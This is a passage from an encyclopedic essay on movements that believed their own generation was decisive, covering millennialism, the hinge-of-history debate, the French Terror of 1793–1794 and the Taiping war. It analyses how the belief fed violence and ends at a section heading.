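# Harms done by movements convinced their generation was decisive

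## What it means to believe one's own generation is decisive

To believe one's own generation is decisive is to believe that people now alive will settle humanity's future for good. Revolutionaries, prophets, eugenicists (who seek to improve a population's heredity by controlling who has children), population planners and opponents of modern technology have held versions of this belief. Some of them took it as permission to kill, sterilise or coerce. The cases range from the Terror of 1793–1794 in revolutionary France to recent attacks on companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI). In nearly all of them, it is hard to say how much of the harm the belief caused. Many other people have held the belief and hurt nobody, and some of the dangers they worried about were real.

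Billet, White, Shariff and colleagues (2026), in *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive*, report that one-third of Americans expect the world to end within their lifetime. Expecting the end differs from believing that one's own generation decides how it turns out, and the psychologists scored the two separately. According to the UCI School of Social Ecology, they asked how near people think the end is, whether humans or supernatural forces will cause it, and how much control people think they have over it. Billet told the German broadcaster DW that those who see a personal role for themselves, and expect a utopia afterwards, can tolerate threats that distress other people. This finding concerns coping and doesn't show what such people would be willing to do.

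### The four parts of the belief

Plenty of people think they live in important times. A candidate who calls the next election the most important in living memory still expects another one to follow, and a general who calls a battle decisive usually means decisive for the war. Belief in a decisive generation is stronger than this, and it has four parts:

1. The future of humanity is at stake.
2. The outcome will be permanent. There is a point of no return, a moment after which nobody can prevent or undo what has happened.
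3. The time to act is short.
4. We are the ones who must act.

If any of these is missing, there is much less reason to hurry. If the outcome is not permanent, a movement that fails can try again, and so can its opponents. If there is plenty of time, the movement can try to persuade people, or find out that it was wrong. If somebody else will act, such as God or a later and wiser generation, the believer can wait. And if the stakes are a city or a harvest, the situation is an ordinary emergency of the kind governments have rules for.

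A speech from ancient China has all four parts. Li Si, an adviser to the ruler of Qin, urged him to annihilate the rival feudal lords and unify the world, by which he meant the Chinese states. He called it "the one moment in 10,000 ages". If the ruler missed it, the lords would recover and form an alliance, and then not even a man with the virtues of the legendary Yellow Emperor could take their lands. The philosopher William MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, quotes the speech as an example of salience bias: people see the importance of what is going on around them much more easily than that of events in the past or in an unknown future. Qin did unify China, but the dynasty then lasted about fifteen years.

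### Millennialism, religious and secular

Scholars of religion have studied beliefs of this kind under the name millennialism, or millenarianism. The word goes back to the Book of Revelation, which foretells a thousand-year reign of Christ and the martyrs. Norman Cohn, a historian of medieval Christian revolutionaries, gave the classic definition of millennialists as people who expect a salvation that is collective, earthly, imminent, total, and brought about by supernatural powers. Catherine Wessinger (2024), in *Why Study Millennialism Today?*, broadens this definition because some newer movements do not fit it. Members of Heaven's Gate, an American group who killed themselves in 1997, expected to leave the earth and live on a spacecraft. Wessinger defines millennialism as "belief in an imminent transition to a collective salvation", on earth or in heaven, which a divine or superhuman agent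 will achieve alone or with human help.

Believing that God will do everything is very different from believing that humans will help. People who expect God to do everything still believe that the stakes are high, the outcome is permanent and time is short, but they see no task for themselves beyond being ready. According to the encyclopedia article *New Religious Movements*, the quietest groups wait for God to destroy the world, and meanwhile preach or keep apart from sinful society.

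Wessinger divides millennialism into two main forms. Catastrophic millennialists believe humanity is so corrupt that the old world must be destroyed violently before the new one can begin. Progressive millennialists believe people can build the perfect society themselves by following a divine or superhuman plan. She developed the progressive category from the case of Annie Besant (1847–1933), a British socialist who moved to India, campaigned for home rule and announced the coming of a World-Teacher. In *How the Millennium Comes Violently* (2000), Wessinger still described progressive millennialists as people who do social work and bring in the new age without catastrophe.

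Three contributors to another book of hers from the same year persuaded her that this was too kind, arguing that Mao's Great Leap Forward, the Khmer Rouge government in Cambodia and Nazism were all progressive millennial movements. About thirty million people starved to death in the Great Leap Forward, and about two million died under the Khmer Rouge. All three movements believed in progress and wanted to speed it up, and they treated people who seemed to stand in the way as obstacles to everyone's salvation. Wessinger concludes that the two forms tend to be hard to tell apart among revolutionaries, since both divide the world sharply into good and evil and look for hidden enemies.

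She also describes people who think they can avert the catastrophe. Most have tried to do it by prayer, chanting or other spiritual practice, but she includes the Nazis because they believed that Jews would destroy the Germans unless the Germans killed them first. This type comes closest to the full four-part belief, since whether the catastrophe happens depends on what the believers do before it is too late.

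Most millennial movements are not violent, as the historian J. Gordon Melton stressed to Wessinger early in her research. Members of the Rectified Confucian Way in South Korea, for instance, believe their millennium began in 1988 and are working patiently to complete it through family rituals and etiquette camps for children.

None of the four convictions requires belief in a god. A communist can think that the revolution will end class rule everywhere, that class rule will not return, that conditions are ripe now, and that the party must lead. Someone who fears that a new technology will kill everyone can reach all four from real or supposed scientific evidence. CenSAMM's *Millenarianism, Millennialism, Chiliasm, and Millenarism* (2021), an entry in a scholarly dictionary of such movements, also covers secular groups. Wessinger's wording fits these groups less well, because it includes Maoists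 only if the laws of history count as a superhuman plan. CenSAMM also warns that liberals have used millenarian language to dismiss rivals on the left and right as fanatics.

After the Second World War, Eric Voegelin, Karl Löwith and Cohn argued that communism and Nazism descended from Christian millennialism. They traced this descent back to Joachim of Fiore, a twelfth-century abbot who divided history into three ages. Svenungsson (2022) explains in *Millenarianism* that later research has considerably weakened their argument. Voegelin and Löwith knew Joachim only at second hand, and there is little evidence that he wanted to overthrow anyone. The philosopher Hans Blumenberg objected that a likeness between medieval hopes of redemption and modern hopes of emancipation does not prove that one produced the other. Matthias Riedl has since reconstructed a less direct link, from Joachim through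 radical Franciscans and the sixteenth-century preacher Thomas Müntzer to Marxists who claimed Joachim and Müntzer as forerunners.

Whether this belief descends from Joachim of Fiore matters little to the question of harm. Historians can tell from what the Jacobins and the Bolsheviks said and wrote whether either group thought its own generation decisive.

### The hinge of history

A version of the belief is also a respectable position in philosophy. The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in 1984 that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history, and in 2011 that "we live during the hinge of history", because science was rapidly giving people power over their surroundings and themselves. He thought that if humanity survived this dangerous period, its descendants could spread through the galaxy. MacAskill identifies two views behind such claims. On the "time of perils" view,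 named after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan's, humanity has acquired the means to destroy itself before the wisdom to handle them, but the danger will pass if it survives. On the "value lock-in" view, which MacAskill associates with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a coming technology, most likely AI that surpasses humans, will let the people alive at the time fix their values in place indefinitely. Parfit was writing about centuries, but MacAskill tests the stronger claim that people alive today are among the very most influential who will ever live.

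MacAskill thinks it quite unlikely that people today are among the most influential who will ever live. By influence he means how much expected good a person can do by spending a given amount of resources directly rather than investing them for later. His main argument starts from base rates. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, the prior chance of being among the million most influential is one in a million trillion. If only a hundred trillion are to come, it is one in a hundred million. To raise even that second figure to one in ten, the evidence would have to favour the claim by a factor of about ten million, whereas a trial that just reaches statistical significance gives a factor of about three. People have only informal arguments about future events, so anyone who concludes that they are this influential has more likely made a mistake. MacAskill also argues from the trend.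 A well-educated European of 1600 believed in werewolves and thought slavery natural, and would have done more good by passing resources on to people today. People today are probably in the same position relative to their successors. He grants that rapid economic growth and life on a single planet make the present unusual.

Andreas Mogensen replied in *The hinge of history hypothesis* (2022) that MacAskill assumes humanity will survive and settle the stars, whereas Parfit worried that it might not survive. If extinction is possible, the prior can be far larger, because the correct prior is the average of one over the population rather than one over the average population. For example, if there is a 10% chance that the present 7.7 billion people are the last, the chance of being among the million most influential people is at least about one in 77,000. MacAskill's view has since shifted. In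 a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that reasoning from the details of a situation had done better than base rates on the coronavirus, solar power and AI. He called the next five or ten years "a special time", since AI can grow from a tiny share of the economy to a large one only once. The question remains open, and a person can take seriously the idea that their own time is decisive without being a fanatic.

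### The argument from decisive stakes

Believing that one's generation is decisive leads to violence only when combined with other beliefs. The historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin described the reasoning in "A Message to the 21st Century" (1994; published in The New York Review of Books, October 23, 2014). He wrote that people who are truly convinced a perfect society is within reach must believe that "no price can be too high to pay" for it. They will think that only the stupid and malevolent could resist. They start with persuasion, and if that fails they turn to laws, then coercion, and finally "terror, slaughter". Berlin named Lenin as someone who believed this.

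Berlin's believers have a paradise in view and no particular deadline. With a deadline, persuasion and law start to look like a waste of time. With a catastrophe to prevent, nobody needs to promise a paradise at all. Set out in plain premises, the argument from decisive stakes runs:

1. What people do now will settle humanity's future for good.
2. The gap between the good outcome and the bad one is greater than any harm that extreme means would do to people now alive.
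3. Ordinary means, such as persuasion, elections and courts, will fail or take too long.
4. Extreme means would make the good outcome more likely.
5. When this much depends on an action, people may set aside the ordinary moral and legal limits on it.

Therefore those who understand the situation may, and perhaps must, use extreme means. "Extreme means" covers killing, violent coercion, and the suspension of basic rights or lawful government.

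Only the first premise comes directly from the belief in a decisive generation, and a person can accept it while rejecting any of the others. The practical question in MacAskill's paper is whether altruists should give their money away now or invest it for later. That question is far removed from terror, though the philosopher Peter Singer has warned that talk of a hinge of history could lead to harm.

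### Three questions for each case

Anyone who wants to know what part this reasoning played in a particular atrocity has three things to find out.

The best evidence of what the people responsible believed is what they said and wrote before and during the harm, both in public and to each other, because afterwards they have a motive to claim it was necessary. Each of the four parts needs checking, because a government can talk about a new era for mankind while its ministers worry mostly about the next harvest.

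Believing that one's own generation is decisive does not by itself determine what people will do about it. Wessinger's examples of people who hoped to avert a catastrophe include both Catholics who said the rosary and the Nazis who carried out the Holocaust. At some point a leader or writer has to go from "this is urgent" to "therefore we may do this", and we can often find where.

The hardest question is whether the harm would have happened without the belief, since wars, famines, old hatreds and personal ambition kill people even where no one holds such a belief. Opponents can also contribute. In 1993 federal agents in Texas raided and then besieged the Branch Davidians, a community that expected the last days, and seventy-six of them died on the final day of the siege. Wessinger argues that the agents' tactics strengthened the group's faith in their leader's prophecies, which someone who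 looked only at the group's theology would miss. Usually the best one can do is compare the group with similar governments or groups that lacked the belief, or with the same people before they held it. This tends to give only a rough share of the blame, and people can reasonably disagree about its size.

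## The Terror in revolutionary France, 1793–1794

In 1793 and 1794 the revolutionary government of France arrested at least 300,000 people as suspects and put nearly 17,000 to death by formal sentence. Historians usually call this repression the Terror. Its leaders explained themselves at length in speeches to the national assembly, so historians can check fairly closely whether they thought their generation was decisive, and how they came to argue that their enemies had no right to legal protection. It is harder to work out how many deaths to attribute to that argument, because France was also fighting a civil war and most of its neighbours.

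### A republic under attack

An elected assembly, the National Convention, abolished the monarchy in September 1792 and guillotined Louis XVI in January 1793. By that summer the new republic was close to collapse. According to an extract from the historian Peter McPhee in the University of Trieste's *Contabilità numerica delle vittime e recenti definizioni del Terrore*, most of Europe was at war with France in July, and foreign troops had crossed its borders in the north-east, south-east and south-west. The army had failed to stop a rising in the Vendée, in the rural west, and Lyon was openly fighting the Convention. Paris was also short of grain, and prices were soaring. In September the Convention capped the prices of necessities, from fresh meat and firewood to wooden shoes, as the text in Columbia University's *The Maximum (29 September 1793)* shows.

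The Jacobins, members of a radical political club, dominated the Convention by then. Armed crowds in Paris had helped them expel their main rivals, the Girondins, in early June. A Committee of Public Safety, which came to have twelve members, did much of the work of government. Two of them, Maximilien Robespierre and the much younger Louis-Antoine de Saint-Just, did the most to explain the government's purpose as it saw it.

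### Speaking for mankind

In the spring of 1793 Saint-Just told the Convention that if its work collapsed, the rights of man would be lost. On 8 July, reporting on the arrested Girondins, he said that the liberty of the world was under blockade in Paris. He already held something close to a belief that his generation was decisive, yet in the same speech he asked the deputies to forgive most of the prisoners, whom he considered foolish rather than criminal.

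Robespierre gave the fullest statement of the belief in a decisive generation, with all four of its parts, on 17 November in a survey of foreign affairs, *Rapport, présenté par Robespierre au nom du comité de salut public*. He predicted that if France fell, the great powers would swallow the small German states, the Americans would return to their old masters, and human reason would retreat into ignorance and barbarism. He asked who would ever dare to make war on tyranny again after such an example. He told the deputies that they were fighting for everyone then alive and everyone who would ever exist, and that they had to save the republic within a few months.

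Some of this was propaganda. The Convention ordered the report translated and distributed abroad, and Robespierre wanted the Swiss and the Americans to stay friendly, so he had a good reason to tell them that their freedom depended on France. He also said that the republic was immortal and that no human power could drive liberty out of France, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the next few months would decide everything. But he used similar language about policy at home in *On the Principles of Political Morality*, his speech of 5 February 1794. He told the deputies that the revolution would fulfil "the destiny of man" and let its makers see the dawn of universal happiness, and that the French were the first people to establish real democracy.

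### How enemies lost the protection of the law

The Jacobins first put someone outside the law at the king's trial. In November 1792 Saint-Just argued that the Convention should judge Louis as an enemy, because courts exist for members of the community and a king had never been one. He wanted to apply the law of nations, which governs how peoples treat foreign enemies. Ordinary procedure might let Louis escape, and Saint-Just insisted that the king must reign or die. He added that anyone who fussed over the just punishment of a king would never found a republic. Dan Edelstein, a scholar of French literature and political thought, argues in *The Terror of Natural Right* (2009) that this case became a model for the Jacobins. Once they had treated one man as an enemy of the human race, they could treat rebels and eventually each other the same way.

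On 10 October 1793 Saint-Just, speaking for the Committee, asked the Convention to declare the government revolutionary until the peace. He said that it had to punish the indifferent as well as traitors. The Convention agreed, shelving a democratic constitution that voters had approved that summer. Much of the decree was practical. The clauses in Alpha History's *The National Convention creates emergency government (1793)* cover requisitions, a year's food for Paris, and garrisons in disloyal cities, paid for by the rich. On paper, these emergency powers suspended normal rules only until peace came, but nobody knew when that would be.

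On 25 December 1793, Robespierre set out a theory of revolutionary government. He said that a constitutional government preserves a republic and mainly protects individuals against the state. A revolutionary government has to found the republic while at war, so it must protect the state against everyone who attacks it, and it has to act faster and under looser rules. It owes good citizens the protection of the nation and its enemies "only death". He told the deputies not to look for this theory in books, since no political writer had foreseen the Revolution. An ordinary wartime government could have made most of this case. The idea that they were founding a republic added a reason to ignore precedent, and the thought that a republic lost now would not get a second chance.

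On 5 February 1794 Robespierre said that the government owed protection only to peaceable citizens. He held that only republicans were citizens, and that royalists and conspirators were strangers or enemies. He argued that a popular government in revolution needed both virtue and terror, and that terror was simply "justice prompt, severe and inflexible". Three weeks later Saint-Just told the deputies that they were not the prisoners' judges, because the detentions were made for public safety and had never been a judicial matter.

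This reasoning is flawed because a trial is how a state finds out whether the accused is an enemy. If enemies have no right to a proper trial, someone has to identify them beforehand, and in France the government and its local committees did this. Robespierre saw part of the danger. He warned in December that the republic would die on the day such power fell into treacherous hands, but the only safeguard he offered was the good faith of the people who held it.

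### The laws and the courts

The Law of Suspects, which the Convention passed on 17 September 1793, ordered the arrest of all suspects still at large. The text in the Center for History and New Media's *The Law of Suspects* counted people as suspects if their conduct, friendships, comments or writings favoured "tyranny or federalism" (federalism meant resistance to Paris), or if the authorities had refused them a certificate of patriotism. The text in History Skills' *Historical sources on the Reign of Terror during the French Revolution* also includes former nobles and their relatives who had not constantly shown their devotion to the Revolution. Such people had to prove their innocence. The radical priest Jacques Roux thought the law wise in itself, but warned at the time that anyone who applied it strictly could jail a "prodigious number" of French people. The historian Timothy Tackett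 puts the number of arrests at 300,000, including suspects under guard at home.

The Revolutionary Tribunal in Paris tried the best-known prisoners. The Convention had set it up in March 1793 with a jury of twelve. According to the New World Encyclopedia's *Revolutionary Tribunal*, the jurors were chosen from politically reliable activists. Even so, the tribunal acquitted almost as many people as it sentenced to death. The historian Jean-Clément Martin reports 2,357 acquittals and 2,639 death sentences between 1793 and 1795.

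The Law of 22 Prairial (10 June 1794) took away most of what remained of the defence. The Center for History and New Media's *The Law of 22 Prairial Year II (10 June 1794)* gives its terms. Death became the only penalty, so jurors had to choose between death and acquittal. "Enemies of the people" now included those who spread false news, discouraged others or corrupted the public conscience. Jurors could convict on "moral" proof, and the tribunal could usually dispense with witnesses once it had proof of any kind. The law granted counsel to slandered patriots but refused it to conspirators, even though the tribunal had yet to decide whether the accused was a conspirator. The tribunal sentenced about 1,400 people to death in the next seven weeks, according to the scholarly article *The Law of 22 Prairial*.

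### The dead

Nearly all later death counts start from the American historian Donald Greer's *Incidence of the Terror during the French Revolution* (1935). Greer counted death sentences from every kind of revolutionary court, including military commissions, and then estimated the deaths with no verdict on record. He largely left out the Vendée, for which historians now rely on a demographic study directed by Jacques Hussenet.

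| Deaths | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Executed under sentence | 16,594 | Greer |
| Killed without trial | 10,000–12,000 | Greer |
| Died in prison | 10,000–12,000 | Greer |
| Inhabitants of the Vendée region | about 170,000 | Hussenet |
| Republican soldiers in the Vendée | about 30,000 | Hussenet |

Most victims were ordinary people. Almost 60% of those the courts condemned were peasants and workers, about 8% were nobles, and between 6% and 7% were clergy.

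The Vendée death tolls cover both sides and include battle deaths, so they are not a count of executions. But General Turreau's "infernal columns" massacred civilians there in 1794, after the republic had beaten the main rebel army. Reynald Secher, who put the region's losses at about 117,000, called the repression a genocide. Martin rejects the word, and Hussenet prefers "massacres" and "war crimes".

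### Circumstances or ideology

The geography of the executions suggests that war and revolt caused most of the killing. By far the most executions took place in departments (administrative districts) that the risings had touched. Tackett notes that six departments had no executions and that well over a third had fewer than ten. Michel Biard and Marisa Linton, in *Terror: The French Revolution and Its Demons* (2021), say that about three-quarters of the death sentences fell on people who had taken up arms against the republic. Jacobin clubs all over France heard the same speeches, so if the speeches had been the main cause, the deaths should have been spread more evenly.

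Greer also found that one decree led to more executions than all the other laws together. The Convention passed it on 19 March 1793 in response to the Vendée rising, and it required death within twenty-four hours for rebels caught with weapons. The Girondins still had their seats at the time, and Saint-Just's October speech was more than six months away.

François Furet, the best-known critic of the explanation from circumstances, argued that it did not fit the timing of the executions. The encyclopedia article *Reign of Terror* reports his point that the danger was greatest in mid-1793, when the Revolutionary Tribunal was doing relatively little, and that executions rose after the threats had shrunk. Furet thought revolutionary ideology explained the Terror better, because it treated the people as having a single will and so made opposition look like treason. His objection about timing is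 weaker than it looks for the country as a whole, because executions peaked around the turn of 1794, just after the main revolts collapsed, and the government could execute rebels only after capturing them.

The objection is much stronger for Paris. Julia Douthwaite, whose count Martin cites, found 377 people condemned there from November 1793 to March 1794 and 2,229 from April to July. On 26 June the French army beat the Austrians at Fleurus, which removed the main threat of invasion, but the tribunal kept up its pace for another month. Condemnations rose partly because the government had closed most provincial revolutionary courts in the spring and sent their cases to the capital. The Amis de Robespierre's *Robespierre et la loi du 22 prairial*, an article from a society sympathetic to him, mentions another explanation historians have offered, which is that the prisons were overcrowded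 and the government feared plots inside them. Overcrowding might explain why trials became faster, but it hardly explains why the accused lost their lawyers.

Fear might explain the violence. In late May 1794 a man shot at a member of the Committee of Public Safety, and the next day guards arrested a young woman carrying two small knives at Robespierre's lodgings. In *The Furies* (2000), Arno Mayer argued that revolution and counter-revolution drove each other to greater violence. Tackett puts more weight on the leaders' state of mind. He thinks a "political culture of violence" had grown up among them before the Terror began and made state violence seem almost inevitable. In her own research, Linton stresses how much the leaders feared one another. With Biard, she rejects both the claim that circumstances left the revolutionaries no choice and the claim that the revolutionaries provided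 the model for twentieth-century dictatorships, although the Bolsheviks did later cite them as a precedent.

Linton's position fits the evidence best. Governments that did not believe their generation was decisive have also been brutal when fighting foreign and civil wars at once, and Martin compares the treatment of peasants in the Vendée with English treatment of the Irish. Comparing Robespierre in 1793 with Robespierre in 1791, when he asked for the abolition of the death penalty, is of limited help because his circumstances had changed as much as his opinions.

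Belief in a decisive generation probably explains only a small part of the death toll in the Vendée and the rebel cities, where most people died. It may have made a settlement with the rebels harder to reach, though nobody can quantify this effect. Its clearest contribution was the doctrine that enemies of the republic had no claim to legal protection, a doctrine the government kept extending as the danger receded. The deaths hardest to attribute to the war are those of the roughly 1,400 people condemned under the Law of 22 Prairial. They were about one in twelve of those executed under sentence, and fewer than one in a hundred of all the dead once the Vendée is included.

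### How it stopped

Military victories did not persuade Robespierre to end the Terror. In December he had said that success sends the weak to sleep, and in February he called it unpardonable to treat a few victories as the end of the danger. Other deputies concluded from the victory at Fleurus that the Terror could end. They were also afraid, because no deputy could feel safe after the government executed Georges Danton, one of the most famous men in the Convention, in April. On 26 July Robespierre accused colleagues of conspiracy without naming most of them, which gave many people reason to think they were next.

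The next day, 9 Thermidor, Saint-Just brought the Convention a speech in which he began by saying that someone had withered his heart during the night, and that he would now speak only to the deputies. The deputies cut him off and refused to hear Robespierre. In the record of the sitting on Persée, Robespierre complains that he will never get the floor, and a member replies that Robespierre had not wanted them to hear Danton. The Convention ordered the arrest of both men. When they escaped to the city hall, it declared them outlaws, and too few armed supporters stayed to defend them. Outlaws had no right to a trial, so the tribunal only had to confirm their identities before sending them to the guillotine on 28 July.

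The deputies could do this because the Convention still existed and had kept the authority to arrest the Committee's members. It had given the Committee enormous power but renewed its mandate every month. Few of the men who led the attack were moderates. Jean-Marie Collot d'Herbois, who presided that day, had helped direct mass shootings in Lyon. Within days the Convention repealed the Law of 22 Prairial, and it began to release suspects. Martin argues that the victors then made Robespierre the scapegoat for violence that many of them had shared in. The revolutionary government continued in a weaker form until the Convention dissolved in October 1795.

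## The Taiping war in China, 1850–1864

Between 1850 and 1864 a religious movement called the Taiping ("great peace") fought the Qing dynasty for control of China, in what was probably the deadliest civil war in history. Its leader, Hong Xiuquan, believed that God had sent him to rid the world of demons. He came to count the Manchus among these demons. They were a people from the north-east who had conquered China in the seventeenth century and still ruled it. His armies killed Manchu men, women and children in the cities they took. Most estimates of the war's death toll range from 20 to 30 million. Hunger and disease caused most of the deaths, and the Qing armies also massacred people, so it is even harder than in the case of France to say how much of the harm came from the rebels' beliefs.

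### Hong Xiuquan's mission

Hong came from a poor family of Hakkas, a Han Chinese group who had moved into southern China from the north and kept their own dialect. He taught in a village school and hoped to become an official, which meant passing the imperial examinations. In 1837 he failed them for the third time, fell seriously ill and had visions. In the visions, an old man in a black dragon robe, whom Hong took to be his father, grieved that demons had led his people astray. He sent Hong and an "elder brother" down to earth to kill the demons.

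Hong failed again in 1843. A cousin then urged him to read *Good Words to Admonish the Age*, a set of Christian tracts that Hong had picked up in Canton years before and barely looked at. He decided that the old man was God and the elder brother was Jesus, which made Hong God's second son. According to *What Remains by Tobie Meyer-Fong*, a Los Angeles Review of Books review of two histories of the war, Hong thought at this stage that the demons were China's idols. A Victorian magazine article in Dickens Journals Online describes Hong and a companion acquiring two nine-pound swords engraved "Sword for the Extermination of Demons". His friend Feng Yunshan organised the converts, many of them Hakka farmers, miners and charcoal burners, into the God Worshippers' Society.

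Scholars have disagreed about whether the society was millennial. The historian Eugene Boardman tested it against Norman Cohn's definition and found no sense of imminence, because the preachers prepared people for a revolt and did not promise that God might save them at any moment. Peter Russell, in *Christian Millenarianism and the Early Taiping Movement*, replies that in 1850 Hong prophesied a pestilence on unbelievers and told his followers to leave their homes and gather. In January 1851 Hong proclaimed the Taiping Heavenly Kingdom, and from then on his followers thought salvation had already come. He later wrote that Nanjing, his capital, was the New Jerusalem of the Book of Revelation.

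Russell has the stronger argument, but the Taiping do not fit all four parts of the belief in a decisive generation equally well. The stakes were certainly universal and permanent. Gier, in *Religious Nationalism, Violence, and Taiping Christianity*, quotes Hong's claim to divine authority to unite everything in heaven and earth in "one grand dynasty at all times and in all places". Hong's followers also had to do the fighting themselves. The fear of running out of time is mostly missing. Robespierre gave the French deputies a few months to save liberty, whereas the Taiping texts that Russell quotes contain promises of victory but no deadline. Hong hardly needed the argument from decisive stakes, since he believed God had directly ordered him to kill demons.

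### The Manchus become demons

Hong's complaint against the Manchus was political at first. He said that God had divided the world among the nations as a father divides his land among his sons, and that the Manchus had robbed their brothers. Many people in southern China agreed. The Triads, a network of secret societies, wanted to drive out the Manchus and restore the Ming, the previous dynasty. Hong wanted to found his own dynasty, and he also classed the Manchus with the idols as demons. His religion allowed no peace with demons, even if they gave up the throne and went home.

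This language appears in official documents. *Zhen tian ming Tai ping tian guo*, a proclamation by Yang Xiuqing and Xiao Chaogui dated 28 May 1853, announced in its title that they were killing demons on Heaven's orders to save the world. Yang was the movement's chief general, and Xiao, another leader, had died in battle the year before. A decree quoted in the Taiwan Review is more explicit. It says that Hong has a divine commission "to exterminate the Manchus utterly, men, women, and children", and describes everyone who resists as a demon whom the Taiping will kill. The decree's Chinese original is hard to trace, so the exact wording of the English version is weaker evidence than the surviving proclamation. As under the Jacobins, the government decided who had lost any claim to mercy and could keep adding people to that group.

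The Taiping took Nanjing on 19 March 1853. The Manchus there lived with their families in a walled garrison quarter. The rebels killed the men, including soldiers who had surrendered, then drove the women out of the city and burned them to death. One common figure for the dead is 40,000 Manchu civilians, but another account puts all Qing losses in the battle, including soldiers, at about 30,000. Counts of the Manchu-led banner troops range from about 6,000, in the Taiwan Review, to 20,000, and nobody knows exactly how many relatives lived with them. In October a Taiping army marching on Beijing reportedly killed another 10,000 Manchus at Cangzhou. The Taiping carried out similar massacres in other captured cities, and witnesses at Hefei saw them chanting as they killed.

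### Life in the Heavenly Capital

At its height, Hong's government ruled nearly 30 million people from Nanjing. It put men and women in separate quarters. Russell notes that it defined adultery as any sexual relationship, even between husband and wife, and punished it with death. The theory behind these rules was that all men and women were brothers and sisters because God was their father. In 1855 the leaders reversed the policy and ordered people to marry. Officials paired old men with girls and old women with young men, and many women killed themselves.

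The same government banned foot-binding and let women sit the official examinations. Its land plan promised men and women equal plots, so that "nowhere does inequality exist". Followers handed over everything beyond their immediate needs to a Sacred Treasury, which fed and clothed them. This gave some security to the many who had been destitute, but it also made desertion difficult, because a soldier who left had nothing to live on. The government carried out little of the land plan, and by 1859 the leaders had given up on redistribution.

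Worship was compulsory, and boys had to go to church every day to study the Bible and Hong's proclamations. The Taiping burned Confucian books, executed people who sold them, and destroyed Buddhist and Daoist temples. They killed thirty of Nanjing's Catholics and put the rest on trial. According to Gier, twenty-two agreed on Easter Day 1853 to recite the Taiping prayers because they found nothing in them that contradicted their faith. The Taiping sent those who refused to forced labour or the front line, but they tolerated Muslims and left the mosques standing.

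Hong withdrew into his palace in 1853 and governed by written proclamation, while Yang ran the war. Yang also went into trances in which he spoke as God the Father, which gave him authority over Hong, who claimed to be God's son. He once used a trance to expose an assassination plot, which Russell suspects Yang's secret police had uncovered. In September 1856 two other commanders, Wei Changhui and Qin Rigang, slaughtered Yang and his followers on Hong's orders. When a fourth leader, Shi Dakai, objected to the bloodshed, they killed his family as well. Hong then had Wei and Qin executed, and Shi left with much of the army. The movement never recovered its early strength. Nanjing had no assembly that could arrest its leaders the way the Convention had arrested Robespierre, so men who claimed to speak for God could settle a dispute about power only by submitting to their rivals or killing them.

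### Counting the dead

| Deaths | Who gives the figure |
|---|---|
| 10–20 million | Gier |
| 20–30 million | Most historians |
| 30–70 million | Introvigne |
| 70 million | Cao Shuji |

The sociologist of religion Massimo Introvigne gives 30 million deaths as the conservative estimate and 70 million as the maximum, and says the gap shows how little anyone knows. *Stationary Bandits, State Capacity, and the Malthusian Transition* (Xu and Yang, 2018) cites the highest figure, which comes from a 2001 work by the demographic historian Cao Shuji.

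Nobody counted the bodies, and there was no reliable census. The Qing destroyed most Taiping records, and about a tenth survive. Historians have to estimate deaths from the difference between the affected provinces' populations before and after the war, which depends heavily on how far they trust the old registers. The difference also includes people who moved away, perhaps 30 million of them, and children who were never born because of the war. Some versions of the 70 million figure separately list another 30 million for the gap between the actual population and the one expected in peacetime.

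Eyewitness accounts are of limited help. The Qing general Zeng Guofan reported that in parts of southern Anhui a traveller could go all day and see no living person, only "yellow reeds and white bones". The historian Tobie Meyer-Fong points out that the quoted words were a stock poetic phrase for carnage.

Famine and epidemics caused most of the deaths, but no one can give a trustworthy percentage. Both armies contributed to these deaths by destroying crops to starve each other and besieging cities for months or years. When Zeng's troops entered Anqing, on the Yangtze, in 1861, people there were selling human flesh.

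### A war of extermination?

Charles Desnoyers, a historian of China, has argued that the Taiping were genocidal. In *Genocide, Modernity, and the Killing Fields of Jiangnan* (2009), he pointed to the extermination of the Manchus and to a "totalizing, eliminationist approach" to changing society. His main source was the memoir of Li Gui, whom the Taiping held captive from 1860 to 1862. It describes torture, forced labour, child soldiers and the destruction of families. In *The Killing Fields of Jiangnan* (2023), a chapter of the *Cambridge World History of Genocide*, he argues that the movement "bears the hallmarks of current definitions of genocide". He thinks scholars of genocide overlooked it partly because historians had treated the Taiping as progressive revolutionaries. Mao Zedong admired them, and Chinese schoolbooks still honour them. But Kikuchi, in *The Intolerant Ideology of the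 Taiping Heavenly Kingdom*, says that many urban intellectuals in China have recently begun to criticise the movement.

The 1948 United Nations convention defines genocide as acts intended to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part. The killing of the Manchus fits this definition closely. In one city after another, the Taiping killed whole families after the fighting ended, and they had publicly called their victims demons. Desnoyers's wider claim about the movement's attempt to remake Chinese society is weaker. The convention does not cover attacks on a culture, such as burning the Confucian classics, and the Taiping wanted the Han Chinese majority as converts and soldiers.

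Meyer-Fong, in *What Remains*, and Stephen Platt, in *Autumn in the Heavenly Kingdom*, prefer to call the conflict a civil war. They object mainly to the word "rebellion", which implies that the Qing were the rightful government and the Taiping mere outlaws. Meyer-Fong also wants historians to pay less attention to Hong and more to the people who lived through the war and buried the dead. Neither point conflicts with what Desnoyers says about the Manchus, since one side in a civil war can commit genocide.

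"War of extermination" is a poor description of the whole conflict, however, partly because it leaves out what the Qing side did. At Anqing, Zeng's army killed the 16,000 people who had survived its siege. At Suzhou in December 1863, another Qing commander, Li Hongzhang, ordered the deaths of about 10,000 prisoners who had surrendered. Hong had promised that God would defend Nanjing, but he died there during the siege, a few weeks before the city fell in July 1864. Zeng claimed 100,000 enemy soldiers dead, but his unpaid troops also raped, looted and murdered civilians. *Slaughter in Nanjing, 1864* (Far Outliers, 2016) quotes a Chinese official who saw the bodies of children under two whom soldiers had killed "just for sport". Introvigne writes that reprisals against the Hakkas killed at least a million people and themselves approached genocide.

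The Qing armies committed this violence without any promise of a heavenly kingdom. Some of it was looting by hungry men, and some came from the crude way both sides told friends from enemies in captured towns. But Zeng also described the stakes in terms Hong might have recognised, telling his fellow gentry that the Taiping were the worst threat to Confucian teaching "since the dawn of the world".

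### What the belief added

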